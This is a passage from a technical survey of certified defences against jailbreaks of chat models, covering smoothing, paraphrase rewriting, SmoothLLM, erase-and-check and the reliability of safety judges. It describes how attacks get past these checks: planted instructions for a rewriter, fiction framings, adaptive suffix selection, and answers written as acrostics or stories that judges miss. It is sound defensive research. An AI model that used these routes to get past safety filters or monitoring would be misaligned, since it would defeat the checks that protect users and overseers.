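With 1,000 unanimous refusals at α = 0.001, this guarantees a majority only if ε is below about 4.28. For a 12-token paraphrase at temperature 1, the token scores could then differ by at most 0.18, which would make the most likely token only 1.2 times as probable as the least likely one. The paraphrase would be a nearly random string of tokens. A range of 10 would allow far more coherent text, but it would raise ε to 240, far above the limit, so a majority would no longer be guaranteed.

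The bound is weak in practice partly because it applies to every pair of prompts, including a burglary question and a request for a cake recipe. A kernel that satisfied it tightly would make these two prompts indistinguishable. To certify refusals, a developer needs a bound that holds within the rewording set but not between that set and requests that deserve a different answer.

### Rewriting every version to the same text

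In the limiting case, a rewriter turns every wording of a request into one canonical text. The distance between any two wordings is then zero, so they all have the same refusal probability. If the base model is deterministic, the system doesn't need a vote, because the model receives the same text each time.

The argument also works if the rewriter sometimes fails to produce the canonical text. If it succeeds at least 80% of the time on every wording, the distance between the output distributions for any two wordings is at most 0.2. The 80% rate must hold for each wording separately, because a rewriter that succeeds 80% of the time on average might always fail on some wording, and an attacker could look for it.

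A certificate based on canonical rewriting therefore depends entirely on the developer showing that the rewriter maps all paraphrases of a request to the canonical text and doesn't map requests with a different meaning to it. Defining the rewording set as all prompts that the rewriter maps to the canonical text would make the certificate true by definition, but the set might omit real paraphrases or include different requests. For example, a rewriter that turned every prompt into a blank page would put every request in the same set.

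A rewriter could fill in a form with the action, the owner of the property and whether the user has permission. For the neighbour question, it might produce "open a door; neighbour's; permission not stated". The base model receives only the form, so clause order and choice of verb no longer matter. But if the rewriter misclassifies "the house next door" in some paraphrase as the user's property, the form will differ and the base model may answer. The distance between that wording and the original then changes from 0 to 1. One mistake by a deterministic canonical rewriter decides the outcome, whereas one bad copy changes only one vote in a smoothed system that votes over varied copies.

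Language models do make such mistakes. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the tense change turned "Write a detailed review" of a film into "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer a request. They attribute Llama-2's larger loss of utility to its weaker ability to transform prompts faithfully. In *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (2023), ChatGPT paraphrased a complaint about having no phone service and added that "the view makes up for it". Such an invented detail does little harm in a review, but adding "with her permission" to the neighbour question would change which answer is right.

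Instructions inside the prompt are harder to handle, because the rewriter is a language model and may follow them. One PAIR jailbreak asks for an explanation of mail fraud in a fictional world where crime is legal, and tells the model to begin with "Sure, here is an explanation". The summary drops this setting but keeps the story, the fraud and the instruction to begin with "Sure". An attacker could also write instructions for the rewriter itself, such as "When you rewrite this, copy the next paragraph word for word." If the rewriter follows them, the attacker's wording appears in every copy, so taking more votes doesn't help.

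What an attacker gains depends on which text the chat model answers. SemanticSmooth returns an answer to one of the rewritten copies, so an attacker who tricks the rewriter into producing "How do I open my own front door?" only gets an answer to that question. If a system instead used the rewritten text to decide whether to refuse and then sent the original prompt to the chat model, the same trick could get the burglary question past the check.

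### Adding noise to embeddings

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes RESTA, a method that doesn't use a rewriter. RESTA makes ten copies of the prompt and adds random noise to the embeddings of the user's tokens, leaving the system prompt unchanged. For each of the first 20 tokens of the answer, the model predicts the most probable next token for every copy, and RESTA appends the most common prediction to all ten. The model then writes the rest of the answer from the original prompt without noise, since an answer that opens as a refusal usually continues as one.

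On Vicuna-13B, RESTA reduced GCG's success rate from 94% to 9%, while the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.5% to 57.7% and accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 47% to 31.4%. It worked less well against PAIR prompts, which are readable and closer to ordinary rewording. Light noise reduced PAIR's success rate from 84.1% to 50%. Stronger noise reduced it to 30.4% but also lowered instruction-following accuracy to 27.5%. Hase and colleagues tested RESTA on published attack prompts, not on attacks designed to get past it.

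These results are experimental, and RESTA has no certified radius. One of its four noise types is the Gaussian noise used in image certificates, so the radius σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) could in principle apply to a two-way decision such as refuse or comply. But ten unanimous votes at α = 0.001 put the lower bound on p_A at only 0.501, which gives a radius of 0.003σ. A developer could get a larger radius by taking more votes.

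More votes wouldn't help with the noise type behind the GCG and PAIR figures above. This noise only stretches or shrinks each token's embedding along its own direction, to preserve the meaning that the direction may carry. All noisy versions of a token therefore lie on one line through the origin. If two tokens' embeddings point in different directions, their noisy versions lie on different lines and practically never coincide. When an attacker swaps one such token for the other, the total variation distance between the noise distributions of the original and new prompts is 1 at any noise level, so the votes on the original prompt provide no guarantee about the new one.

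Even a valid radius would define a ball of vectors that may not contain the paraphrases. Distance in the ball is measured position by position, so this certificate has the same weakness as a masking certificate. If replacing any word moves its embedding by the same distance, a ball large enough to include the neighbour question with "without a key" moved to the front would also include the homeowner's question. A paraphrase with more or fewer tokens isn't in the same vector space.

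A single embedding for the whole sentence avoids the problem of length. *NLP Verification* (2024) points out that a fixed-size cube around such an embedding does not account for meaning, and also builds regions around the embeddings of actual rewordings. Those regions fit the known rewordings better, but a new paraphrase can still fall outside them.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, measured how well sentence embeddings separate paraphrases from changes in meaning. For each of 209 short questions, GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 versions with a different meaning, and three other language models checked them. Every paraphrase was closer to the original than every changed version for only 30% of the questions with the embedding model text-embedding-3-large, and for 20% with an open embedding model. For the remaining questions, any ball centered on the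 original that contained all the paraphrases would also contain at least one changed version. On 64 longer paragraphs, the embeddings separated the two groups in 100% and 98% of cases. But requests to a chat model are often short, so the results for questions are more relevant.

### A machine-checked certificate that assumes the paraphrases are right

Koomullil's paper also contains a paraphrase-stability certificate, which the proof assistant Lean checks step by step. The developer first declares a finite list of rewordings of a text x. Let E(x) be the embedding of x, scaled to length one, and let R be the largest distance between E(x) and the embedding of any rewording on the list. For every listed rewording x′ and every stored document with an embedding d of length one, the theorem states that

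|E(x)·d − E(x′)·d| ≤ R.

If the similarity between x and the document exceeds a search threshold by more than R, every listed rewording also passes it. Koomullil motivates the certificate with an example in which a synonym moves the embedding by 0.35 but the decision has a margin of 0.10. The theorem would not guarantee the result in that case.

The theorem concerns similarity scores in a search system, not refusals. A developer could apply it to a filter that blocks prompts resembling a stored harmful request, to certify that the filter blocks each listed rewording. But computing R requires the embedding of every rewording on the list, so the developer could instead run the filter on each one. The theorem's advantage is that a single value of R works for any stored document.

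Lean can check the inequality but not whether the listed rewordings mean the same as x, so the certificate includes this as an assumption, ParaphraseOracle. Koomullil places it among the assumptions that neither mathematics nor cryptography can remove, and recommends retesting it every quarter and whenever the paraphrasing program changes. The inequality would also hold for a list of unrelated sentences, so it is a result about paraphrases only if the assumption is true. The guarantee covers only the listed rewordings, and adding a missing paraphrase can increase R and invalidate it.

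The bound was also of little use for predicting when search results would change. Paraphrasing a short question changed the top ten results in 81–85% of cases, and paraphrasing a longer paragraph changed them in 63–73%.

Naming the assumption lets an auditor ask what evidence supports it. In Koomullil's experiment with short questions, the evidence was that the three language models unanimously accepted 95% of the rewritten questions. The models could still make the same systematic errors, which would carry over to a certificate built on their labels.

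## Jailbreak guarantees that rest on an assumption about the attack

A certified radius comes from votes on a prompt that the developer already has, and the guarantee covers every prompt within that radius. Several published guarantees for jailbreak defences instead start from the attacker's prompt and assume that small random changes break the attack, or that the attack sits in one part of the prompt, where a program can delete it. If the assumption is true, the defence works, or probably works, but a developer can't check the assumption for a prompt that nobody has written yet.

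### Voting over misspelt copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that the optimised nonsense suffixes GCG appends to harmful requests are fragile. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in the suffix brought success below 1% for some types of change.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and corrupts a fixed percentage of the characters in each, by inserting random characters, replacing scattered ones or overwriting a contiguous block. It corrupts the whole prompt because the position of any adversarial suffix is unknown. The chat model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as harmful or not. If more than half are labeled harmful, the system returns one of those; otherwise it returns one of the rest.

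Let p be the probability that a single corrupted copy fails to get a harmful answer. Because a tie counts in the defender's favour, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) pᵗ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies, a p of 0.8 gives about 0.99, but a p of 0.4 gives only 0.37. Voting favors the more likely outcome, so adding copies hurts the defender when p is below one half. With 100 copies, a p of 0.4 gives 0.03.

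So everything depends on p. Robey and colleagues derive it from an assumption they call k-instability: the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix change, and succeeds otherwise. Then p is the chance that random corruption hits the suffix at least k times, which is a counting problem. If a prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the wrapper picks M of them to replace, the chance that exactly i fall in the suffix is

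C(m_S, i) C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

Summing this from i = k gives p, apart from a small correction for replacements that pick the original character. The table shows this calculation for the average Llama 2 attack in the SmoothLLM experiments, a 168-character prompt with a 95-character suffix, when the wrapper replaces 10% of the characters.

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | Success with one copy (p) | Success with ten copies |
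|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

A defence that is almost certain to work will therefore usually fail if the attack tolerates two more changed characters. A developer who has the attack can estimate p without the formula by running copies through the model. The formula is needed only for attacks the developer doesn't have, and nobody knows k for those attacks.

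Taken literally, k-instability is also almost certainly false. It requires every string that differs from the suffix in at least k characters to fail. If two suffixes of the same length both work for one request and differ in k or more places, neither is k-unstable. Robey and colleagues call k-instability a simplifying assumption.

A reworded request has no suffix for character changes to break. Suppose the base model explains lock-picking when a user writes "Explain how a person with no key could get into the house next door during the owner's holiday". Replacing nine of its 94 characters leaves the meaning intact. If 60% of such copies still get instructions, p is 0.4, and the vote is less likely to produce a refusal than a single corrupted copy is.

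SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG's suffixes to below 1% on both models when it used scattered replacements and more than six copies. Robey and colleagues also optimised suffixes against a differentiable stand-in for the defended system, and these worked no better than ordinary ones. Against PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, SmoothLLM cut the success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

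The corruption also makes ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that treats a prompt as an attack only if every copy gets a harmful answer, and otherwise returns the model's answer to the original prompt. They report similar robustness for this variant, which is puzzling. If corruption breaks a suffix in most copies, the variant doesn't treat the prompt as an attack, and the model answers the original prompt with the suffix intact. Either the implementation differs from the description or the variant loses the protection that corruption provides.

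### Estimating fragility from attack data

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks stop working at some fixed number of changes. They generated GCG and PAIR prompts from 500 harmful requests for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, then altered more and more characters. Attack success declined gradually and levelled off above zero, so they replace k-instability with a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if at most a fraction ε of the corrupted copies with at least k changes in the suffix still get a harmful answer. This also removes the logical problem with k-instability, because random corruption will hardly ever turn one working suffix into another.

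If every copy with fewer than k changes counts as a failure for the defence, the new bound is

p ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k changes in the suffix).

To choose k and ε, Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit the curve a·e^(−bi) + c to the attack's measured success rate after i changes. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, a is 0.292, b is 0.376 and c is 0.013. A developer who tolerates an ε of 0.05 then needs k = 6. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, the suffix has 100 and the wrapper alters 24. At least six of the changes land in the suffix in 97.8% of copies, so p is at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies for the defense to succeed 95% of the time. By the binomial formula, ten copies give more than 99.99%, and two are enough for 95%.

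These high figures are suspect because of how ε is estimated. The fitted curve starts at about 31% with no characters changed, so most of the prompts behind it weren't working attacks to begin with. If only prompts that worked unchanged can succeed after corruption, about 14% of them still succeed after six changes, not 5%. On its own, this correction makes little difference, since an ε of 0.14 still gives the defense a success rate of 99.8% with ten copies.

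The averaging matters more, because the binomial formula requires the survival rate for one particular attack and the curve gives an average over many. Suppose one working suffix in seven survives nearly any corruption and the other six survive none. The average is the same 14%, but voting stops only six attacks in seven, however many copies the system makes. A developer would have to measure survival separately for each suffix to distinguish this case from one in which every suffix has a 14% survival rate.

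The guarantee is weaker against fluent prompts, even on average. PAIR's success rate declined more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher floor, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra attribute to PAIR's reliance on meaning rather than an exact string. No choice of k can bring ε below that floor. The type of corruption also matters. On the curve they fit to contiguous-block corruption on Llama 2, reaching an ε of 0.05 would take 28 changes in the suffix, more than the 24 characters the wrapper alters in their example.

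The next attack may not resemble those used to fit the curve. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence, and they warn that a developer must refit the curve for each model and attack. An attacker who knows about the wrapper can corrupt candidate prompts at random and keep those that still work. This selection raises ε above anything in the developer's data, and the developer can't tell from the bound that this has happened.

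### Disrupting a prompt and then repairing it

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines SmoothLLM with SemanticSmooth, the paraphrase-based defence of Ji and colleagues. The system corrupts characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then applies one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewriting operations so that the chat model receives normal text. If most copies draw a refusal, the system returns one of them. Otherwise it answers the original prompt.

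The guarantee is a theorem about the vote. For the defence to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

p ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

With ten copies and a δ of 0.05, the theorem requires each copy to draw a refusal with a probability of at least 0.89. The exact binomial formula shows that 0.70 is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. With two copies, which they test as a faster option, the theorem would require a probability of 1.37, so it can't apply.

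The theorem doesn't show that p is high for any attack. To relate p to the amount of corruption q, Lin and colleagues assume that p rises at least in proportion to q, p(q) ≥ p(0) + Lq, and call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a quantity can change, so it can't guarantee that refusals become more common as q grows. The inequality is therefore a further assumption about the attack. For a fluent rewording, p may stay flat as q grows, because the repair step restores the meaning of the request.

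The results for Qwen2.5-7B, the newest of the four models tested, fall far short of what "guaranteed" implies. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions, all in percentages. The attacker prepared the prompts against the undefended model. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack combines several jailbreak strategies.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instruction accuracy |
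|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 32 | 60 | 61.6 |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0 | 24 | 53 | 31.3 |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3 | 6 | 34 | 34.4 |
| SemanticSmooth, trained policy | 2.4 | 14 | 46 | 56.2 |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, trained policy | 1.0 | 10 | 38 | 58.0 |

Repairing the text preserves most of the model's usefulness. The combined method beats SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth on every measure here, but it still lets through 38% of the AutoDAN-Turbo prompts. When Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against the defended Qwen model, the attack's success rate rose only from 10% to 12%.

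### Deleting what the attacker added

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, offer a much firmer guarantee. Their method, erase-and-check, puts a safety filter in front of the chat model. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the remainder, then delete the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
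3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any version.

The proof takes two sentences. If an attacker appends a string s of at most d tokens to a harmful request P, one of the shortened versions is exactly P. So if the filter flags P, erase-and-check blocks P + s, which gives

P(erase-and-check blocks P + s) ≥ P(the filter flags P).

This holds for every possible s, including strings that an attacker optimises with full knowledge of the defence. The developer only has to measure the filter on bare requests. A filter built by prompting Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 400 of those requests, and it caught all 120 that they held back for testing, although others report 99% for it. Even with a perfect score on 120 prompts, the 97.5% lower confidence bound on the detection rate is only about 97%.

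The guarantee covers much longer additions than a majority vote would because one flag is enough to block the prompt. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could certify additions of at most d/2 tokens.

A reworded request is a new P, so the guarantee for the original wording doesn't carry over. Deleting words from the request about the house next door during the owner's holiday can't produce "How do I open my neighbour's front door without a key?" If the filter misses the holiday wording, the inequality still holds, but its right-hand side is zero, so it guarantees nothing. The 92% doesn't help either, because it is an average over 520 fixed wordings and an attacker can choose another. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful request itself to future work. Applying the theorem to a whole rewording set would first require showing that the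 filter flags every paraphrase in it, which is the original problem.

Erase-and-check can also cover additions elsewhere in the prompt, but it takes longer. If the attacker may insert one block anywhere, the method deletes each possible block of up to d tokens in turn. With the DistilBERT filter and blocks of up to 30 tokens, this took 0.30 seconds per prompt on an A100 processor. If the attacker may scatter the added tokens, the method must delete every possible subset of up to d tokens. This took 0.32 seconds per prompt for two tokens, 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six. Those prompts averaged about 14 tokens, whereas a 100-token prompt has about 1.3 billion versions with up to six tokens missing. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions in the simplest case, which still caught more than 90% of GCG attacks but provides no certificate.

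The rule that makes the proof work also causes over-refusal. "How do I kill a person in a video game?" is harmless, but deleting the last four words leaves a question that any reasonable filter should flag, so the system must block the original question whenever d is large enough. The same happens whenever the end of a sentence makes a harmful-sounding beginning harmless, and a better filter makes this over-refusal more likely.

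Kumar and colleagues report that at least 97% of harmless prompts passed the simplest version of erase-and-check with either filter. ChatGPT wrote those prompts, which include requests to describe the life of Marie Curie and the traditions of Halloween, so few of them began in a way that looked dangerous. Lin and colleagues report worse results on instruction-following, where erase-and-check cut accuracy from 38.1% to 19.3% on Vicuna, from 63.2% to 47.2% on GPT-3.5-turbo, and by nearly half on Qwen. The method doesn't alter the prompts it lets through, so if Lin and colleagues implemented it as designed, it must have blocked many harmless instructions.

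### An audit with fluent prompts

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six defences on attacks that don't fit these assumptions. They collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. Most rely on framing, such as fiction or an assumed persona, and contain no separate string that a program could delete. Before the tests, they wrote down how each defence should fail if its assumption was wrong. They then ran the defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, producing 13,800 records. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and three people checked a subset.

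The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The average in the last row weights the models equally.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 | 32 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 | 62.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
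| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 16.0 |

None of the three defences meaningfully lowered the average. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence, since Phi-4 and Granite account for nearly all the successful attacks in every column. The binomial formula predicts this result for SmoothLLM when p depends little on the corruption, because the vote then mostly reproduces what the model would have done without the defence.

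Pratap and colleagues go further and argue that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe, since its rate rose from 24% to 38%. They suggest that misspellings can push a request past a refusal threshold learned from clean text. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The p-value is about 0.03, and the study makes 30 such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. The test also treats the two samples as independent, although both use the same 100 prompts.

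The erase-and-check column gives another reason for caution. DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11%, although a filter can only block prompts and can't make a model answer one it would refuse. Either the results vary considerably between runs or the audit didn't implement the filter as designed. Another result suggests the second explanation. In 283 of the 1,800 records, every shortened version of the prompt counted as unsafe, and Pratap and colleagues report that 91 of these were successful jailbreaks that the defence missed. Kumar and colleagues' rule blocks a prompt if even one version is flagged, so none of the 91 should have reached the model.

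The success rate was also identical, 13.16%, whether the audit deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Pratap and colleagues take this as proof that the attack has no single location. That is probably true of these prompts, but the figures may not measure the certified procedure. They also don't contradict the theorem, which covers only additions to a request that the filter already flags.

SemanticSmooth let through 192 of 1,200 attacks. Paraphrasing a prompt keeps its meaning, which here includes the framing that persuades the model to answer. Pratap and colleagues point out that seven unanimous refusals would have been enough for certification, but such a certificate would cover only the prompt the system received, not other wordings of it.

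The other three defences were a perplexity filter, a smoothing method that masks and refills words, and a monitor for whole conversations. The perplexity filter flagged no prompts in 3,000 records because the attacks read like ordinary text. In a separate test, where attackers spread a request over four turns, the monitor caught 12% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 15% of the other conversations.

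The prompts came from public collections and weren't adapted to the defences, so a determined attacker could probably do better. The prompts' age and popularity may also explain why four of the models refused all 100 without any defence, which left only Phi-4 and Granite with room to improve. Pratap and colleagues measured how often harmless requests were blocked only for the conversation monitor, not for the other defences. The audit also never compares different phrasings of the same request, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

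## Certifying open-ended answers instead of fixed labels

A smoothing certificate is computed from vote counts, so it needs a small set of labels. A topic classifier produces such labels, but a chat model writes free text. Seferis and colleagues call the simplest solution, treating every distinct answer as its own label, essentially useless because the number of labels would be the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum answer length. For answers of 60 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, that is about 10^282 labels.

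Almost every altered copy of a prompt would then get a unique answer. Even if the model gave its most probable token a 95% chance at every step, any particular 60-token answer would come up less than 5% of the time. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, I can't help you get into someone's house" would count as votes for different options. No option would come near a majority, and the certification procedure would abstain even if the model refused all 1,000 copies.

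### Certifying the prompt, the first word or the answer

A developer therefore has to reduce the text to a few labels, using one of the three targets Chen and colleagues describe: the incoming prompt, the opening word "sure" or the judged answer.

Certifying a detector for harmful prompts avoids the need to certify open-ended text, but if the detector lets a prompt through, the model may still refuse it or give a harmful answer.

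To certify that the answer doesn't open with "sure", Chen and colleagues require the probability that it opens with anything else to stay above 1 − 1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. The most probable of V tokens always has a probability of at least 1/V, so a model that always picks the most probable token can't then pick "sure". For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens the threshold is 0.99998, and the masking bound can certify even a single changed token only if the kernel hides more than 99.998% of the prompt. The certificate would also miss an answer that opens with "Here are the steps", or one that declines in the first sentence and gives instructions in the second. A refusal such as "Sure, I see why you're worried, but I can't help with that" would fail the test.

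A judge that labels the whole answer can catch an answer that declines and then complies, so its label comes closest to what a developer wants to know. But the bound is too weak to be useful here. If the kernel hides a quarter of the tokens and an attacker changes two, masking guarantees at most 0.25², or about 6%, of the original refusals. That is enough for a detector with a threshold near zero, but for judged answers it would guarantee only that 6% are safe.

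An equally low threshold for judged answers would block nearly every harmless prompt, because chat models probably decline, or say they can't understand, far more than 46 in a million damaged copies.

### What the judge has to decide

Many answers are neither clear refusals nor full compliance, and the judge's instructions determine how they count. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gives its judge, GPT-4o-mini, a strict definition of refusal. An answer doesn't count as a refusal if it declines but also supplies useful requested content, answers only part of the request, or adds a warning and answers anyway. Clarification questions and garbled text don't count either, unless the text clearly declines.

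*Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses three labels instead: direct refusal, full compliance and safe partial compliance. A safe partial answer recognises the danger and steers the user towards something constructive. Suppose 40% of the answers to altered copies of a burglary question are direct refusals, 35% only give advice on home security, and 25% explain how to get in. If the judge counts the home-security answers as refusals, refusal wins the vote with 75%, but if it counts them as non-refusals, refusal loses with 40%.

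Seferis and colleagues ask a judge whether each answer is harmful or harmless, not whether it is a refusal. The difference matters for smoothing because damaged prompts often produce garbled answers, which are harmless. A system can therefore be certified as harmless without ever explicitly refusing.

Judges seem to agree more on refusals than on compliance. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, two judges gave the same refusal label to 97.9% of 2,376 Gemini answers and 99.3% of 1,794 DeepSeek answers. But on the Gemini answers, replacing one judge with the other raised the measured rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%. In *BanglaShield* (2026), which covers Bangla prompts, two judges agreed on whether the model had complied for only 48.2% of about 24,000 answers. They mostly disagreed about partial and redirecting answers.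 So a developer who wants a reproducible certificate should certify explicit refusals and tell the judge how to label answers that neither fully refuse nor fully comply.

### A guarantee for the model and judge together

The smoothing proof treats the chat model and the judge as a single base model that maps a prompt to a label, so it holds however bad the judge is. Replacing the judge, or updating the model behind it, changes the base model and invalidates the old certificate.

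Guarantees that don't use smoothing depend on the judge in the same way. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives a high-confidence upper bound on the risk that a model generates unsafe text, but it defines that risk through a guardrail model. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's ε, the share of corrupted jailbreaks that still work, counts only answers that a judge labels as successful jailbreaks. If that judge missed a fifth of the successful jailbreaks and raised no false alarms, the true value behind a measured ε of 0.05 would be 0.0625.

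### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

Seferis and colleagues try to work back from the judge's labels to the truth. Let p be the true probability that an altered copy draws a refusal, and q the probability that the judge labels its answer as one. If the judge gets any answer wrong with probability e, then

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e,

and solving for p gives

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

If q is 0.90 and e is 0.05, p is 0.85/0.90, or 0.944. The true rate is higher than the measured one because most responses are refusals, so the judge misses more refusals than it wrongly counts. Under Gaussian noise, this correction would increase the certified radius from 1.28σ to 1.59σ.

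The formula requires the actual error rate. If a developer knows only that the judge errs at most 5% of the time, substituting 0.05 is unsafe, because the judge might make no errors and p would then be 0.90. Seferis and colleagues have a second theorem for an unknown error rate. For a fixed q above one half, the corrected p rises with e, so its lowest value is q, at e = 0. They conclude that a developer can ignore any error rate below one half and still use the radius computed from the judge's labels as a valid one.

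This is correct only if the judge makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate. Let a be the probability that the judge labels a compliant answer as a refusal, and b the probability that it labels a refusal as compliance. The equations become

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a and p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

| Answers labelled as refusals (q) | Compliant answers labelled as refusals (a) | Refusals labelled as compliance (b) | True refusals (p) |
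|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 94.4% |
| 95% | 10% | 0% | 94.4% |
| 60% | 0% | 20% | 75.0% |
| 60% | 34% | 0% | 39.4% |

In the second row, the judge never misses a refusal but labels a tenth of the compliant answers as refusals, so the true rate is slightly below the measured one. In the last row, both error rates are below one half, yet the judge labels most answers as refusals when most comply. Ignoring the error is safe only if a is no more than b × q/(1 − q). A judge that misses no refusals meets this condition only if a is also zero.

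A developer who has an upper limit on a, but no information about b, can use (q − a)/(1 − a), which is the lowest p consistent with those facts. Having people check a random sample of the answers that the judge labelled as refusals is often easier. The true refusal rate is at least q multiplied by the share of those answers that are refusals. If the judge labels all 1,000 altered copies as refusals and people confirm 300 of 300 sampled answers, the lower bounds at α = 0.001 are 0.993 for q and 0.977 for the share. The true refusal rate is then at least their product, 97%, with a combined error probability of at most 0.002.

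### When rewording the prompt also changes the judge's errors

A judge's error rate depends on the answers it labels. If a user words a request as part of a story, the model may reply with a story, and the judge may be worse at recognising harm in fiction. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers in other styles while keeping their meaning. With the storytelling style, the share of harmful answers labelled safe rose by 0.24 for the HarmBench judge, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.12 for WildGuard. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

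An increase of 0.24 could turn a false-refusal rate of 10% into the 34% in the last row of the table. A developer who tests a new wording and sees 60% of answers labelled as refusals might therefore have a system that usually complies.

Within a certified set, the smoothing bound limits this problem because it applies to any property of the answers, including whether a perfect judge would label them as refusals. A developer can therefore use human checks to estimate the true refusal rate for the original prompt, then subtract the kernel's largest possible loss. If the true rate is 94.4% and a rewording can lower it by at most 30 points, at least 64.4% of the answers to the reworded prompt are real refusals, however badly the judge labels them. The human checks have to use answers to altered copies of the original prompt, because an error rate from a public benchmark may be wrong for those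 answers.

Recent evidence suggests that the difference can be large. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four open models to harmful requests, sent directly or through one of four attacks. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges were not much better than chance. For requests sent directly, the HarmBench judge's accuracy fell as low as 45% on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and was at most 58% on answers from Gemma 27B. Adding judges didn't fix this, because for some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

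These figures exaggerate how unreliable judges are on ordinary answers. People labelled only the answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, which excludes most plain refusals. They considered 1,437 of those answers harmful, so most of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms. False alarms make a system seem to refuse less often than it does, so they don't make a certificate overstate refusal. The dangerous mistakes are harmful answers labelled safe, but the audit can't measure how often StrongREJECT makes them because nobody labelled the answers it judged safe.

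*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven safety judges on Chinese answers, and all seven missed most of the harmful ones written as acrostics, in which the first letters or characters of the lines carry the message. On safe answers transformed in two other ways, the median judge wrongly flagged 42% and 32%. A single average error rate hides these differences between formats, and an attacker can ask for whichever format the judge handles worst.

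Seferis and colleagues expect a strong language model to judge harm with near-perfect accuracy, and they use the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 as the judge. Their experiments alter only images, so they don't certify stability under rewording.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Two labels are too few for some purposes. A developer may want to certify that a system keeps giving the same advice, not only that it keeps answering. Seferis and colleagues propose an algorithm that builds its labels as it goes:

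1. Get an answer to the first altered copy and store it with a count of one.
2. For each further answer, ask a language model whether it means the same as one of the stored answers.
3. If it does, add one to that answer's count. Otherwise, store it as a new entry.
4. Return the stored answer with the highest count.

The algorithm compares each new answer only with the stored ones, so the result can depend on the order in which answers arrive. Suppose altered copies of a lock question produce three kinds of answer. Answer A declines and suggests a locksmith, B declines but explains in general how locks work, and C gives full instructions. The language model considers A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A to C. If 40% of the answers are A, 20% are B and 40% are C, three outcomes are possible:

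| First answer to arrive | Resulting groups | Text returned |
|---|---|---|
| A | A and B 60%, C 40% | The refusal |
| B | One group with 100% | The general explanation |
| C | C and B 60%, A 40% | The instructions |

When B matches two stored answers, the table assigns it to the one stored first. The system behaves identically in all three rows, but a different answer appears to have a clear majority in each.

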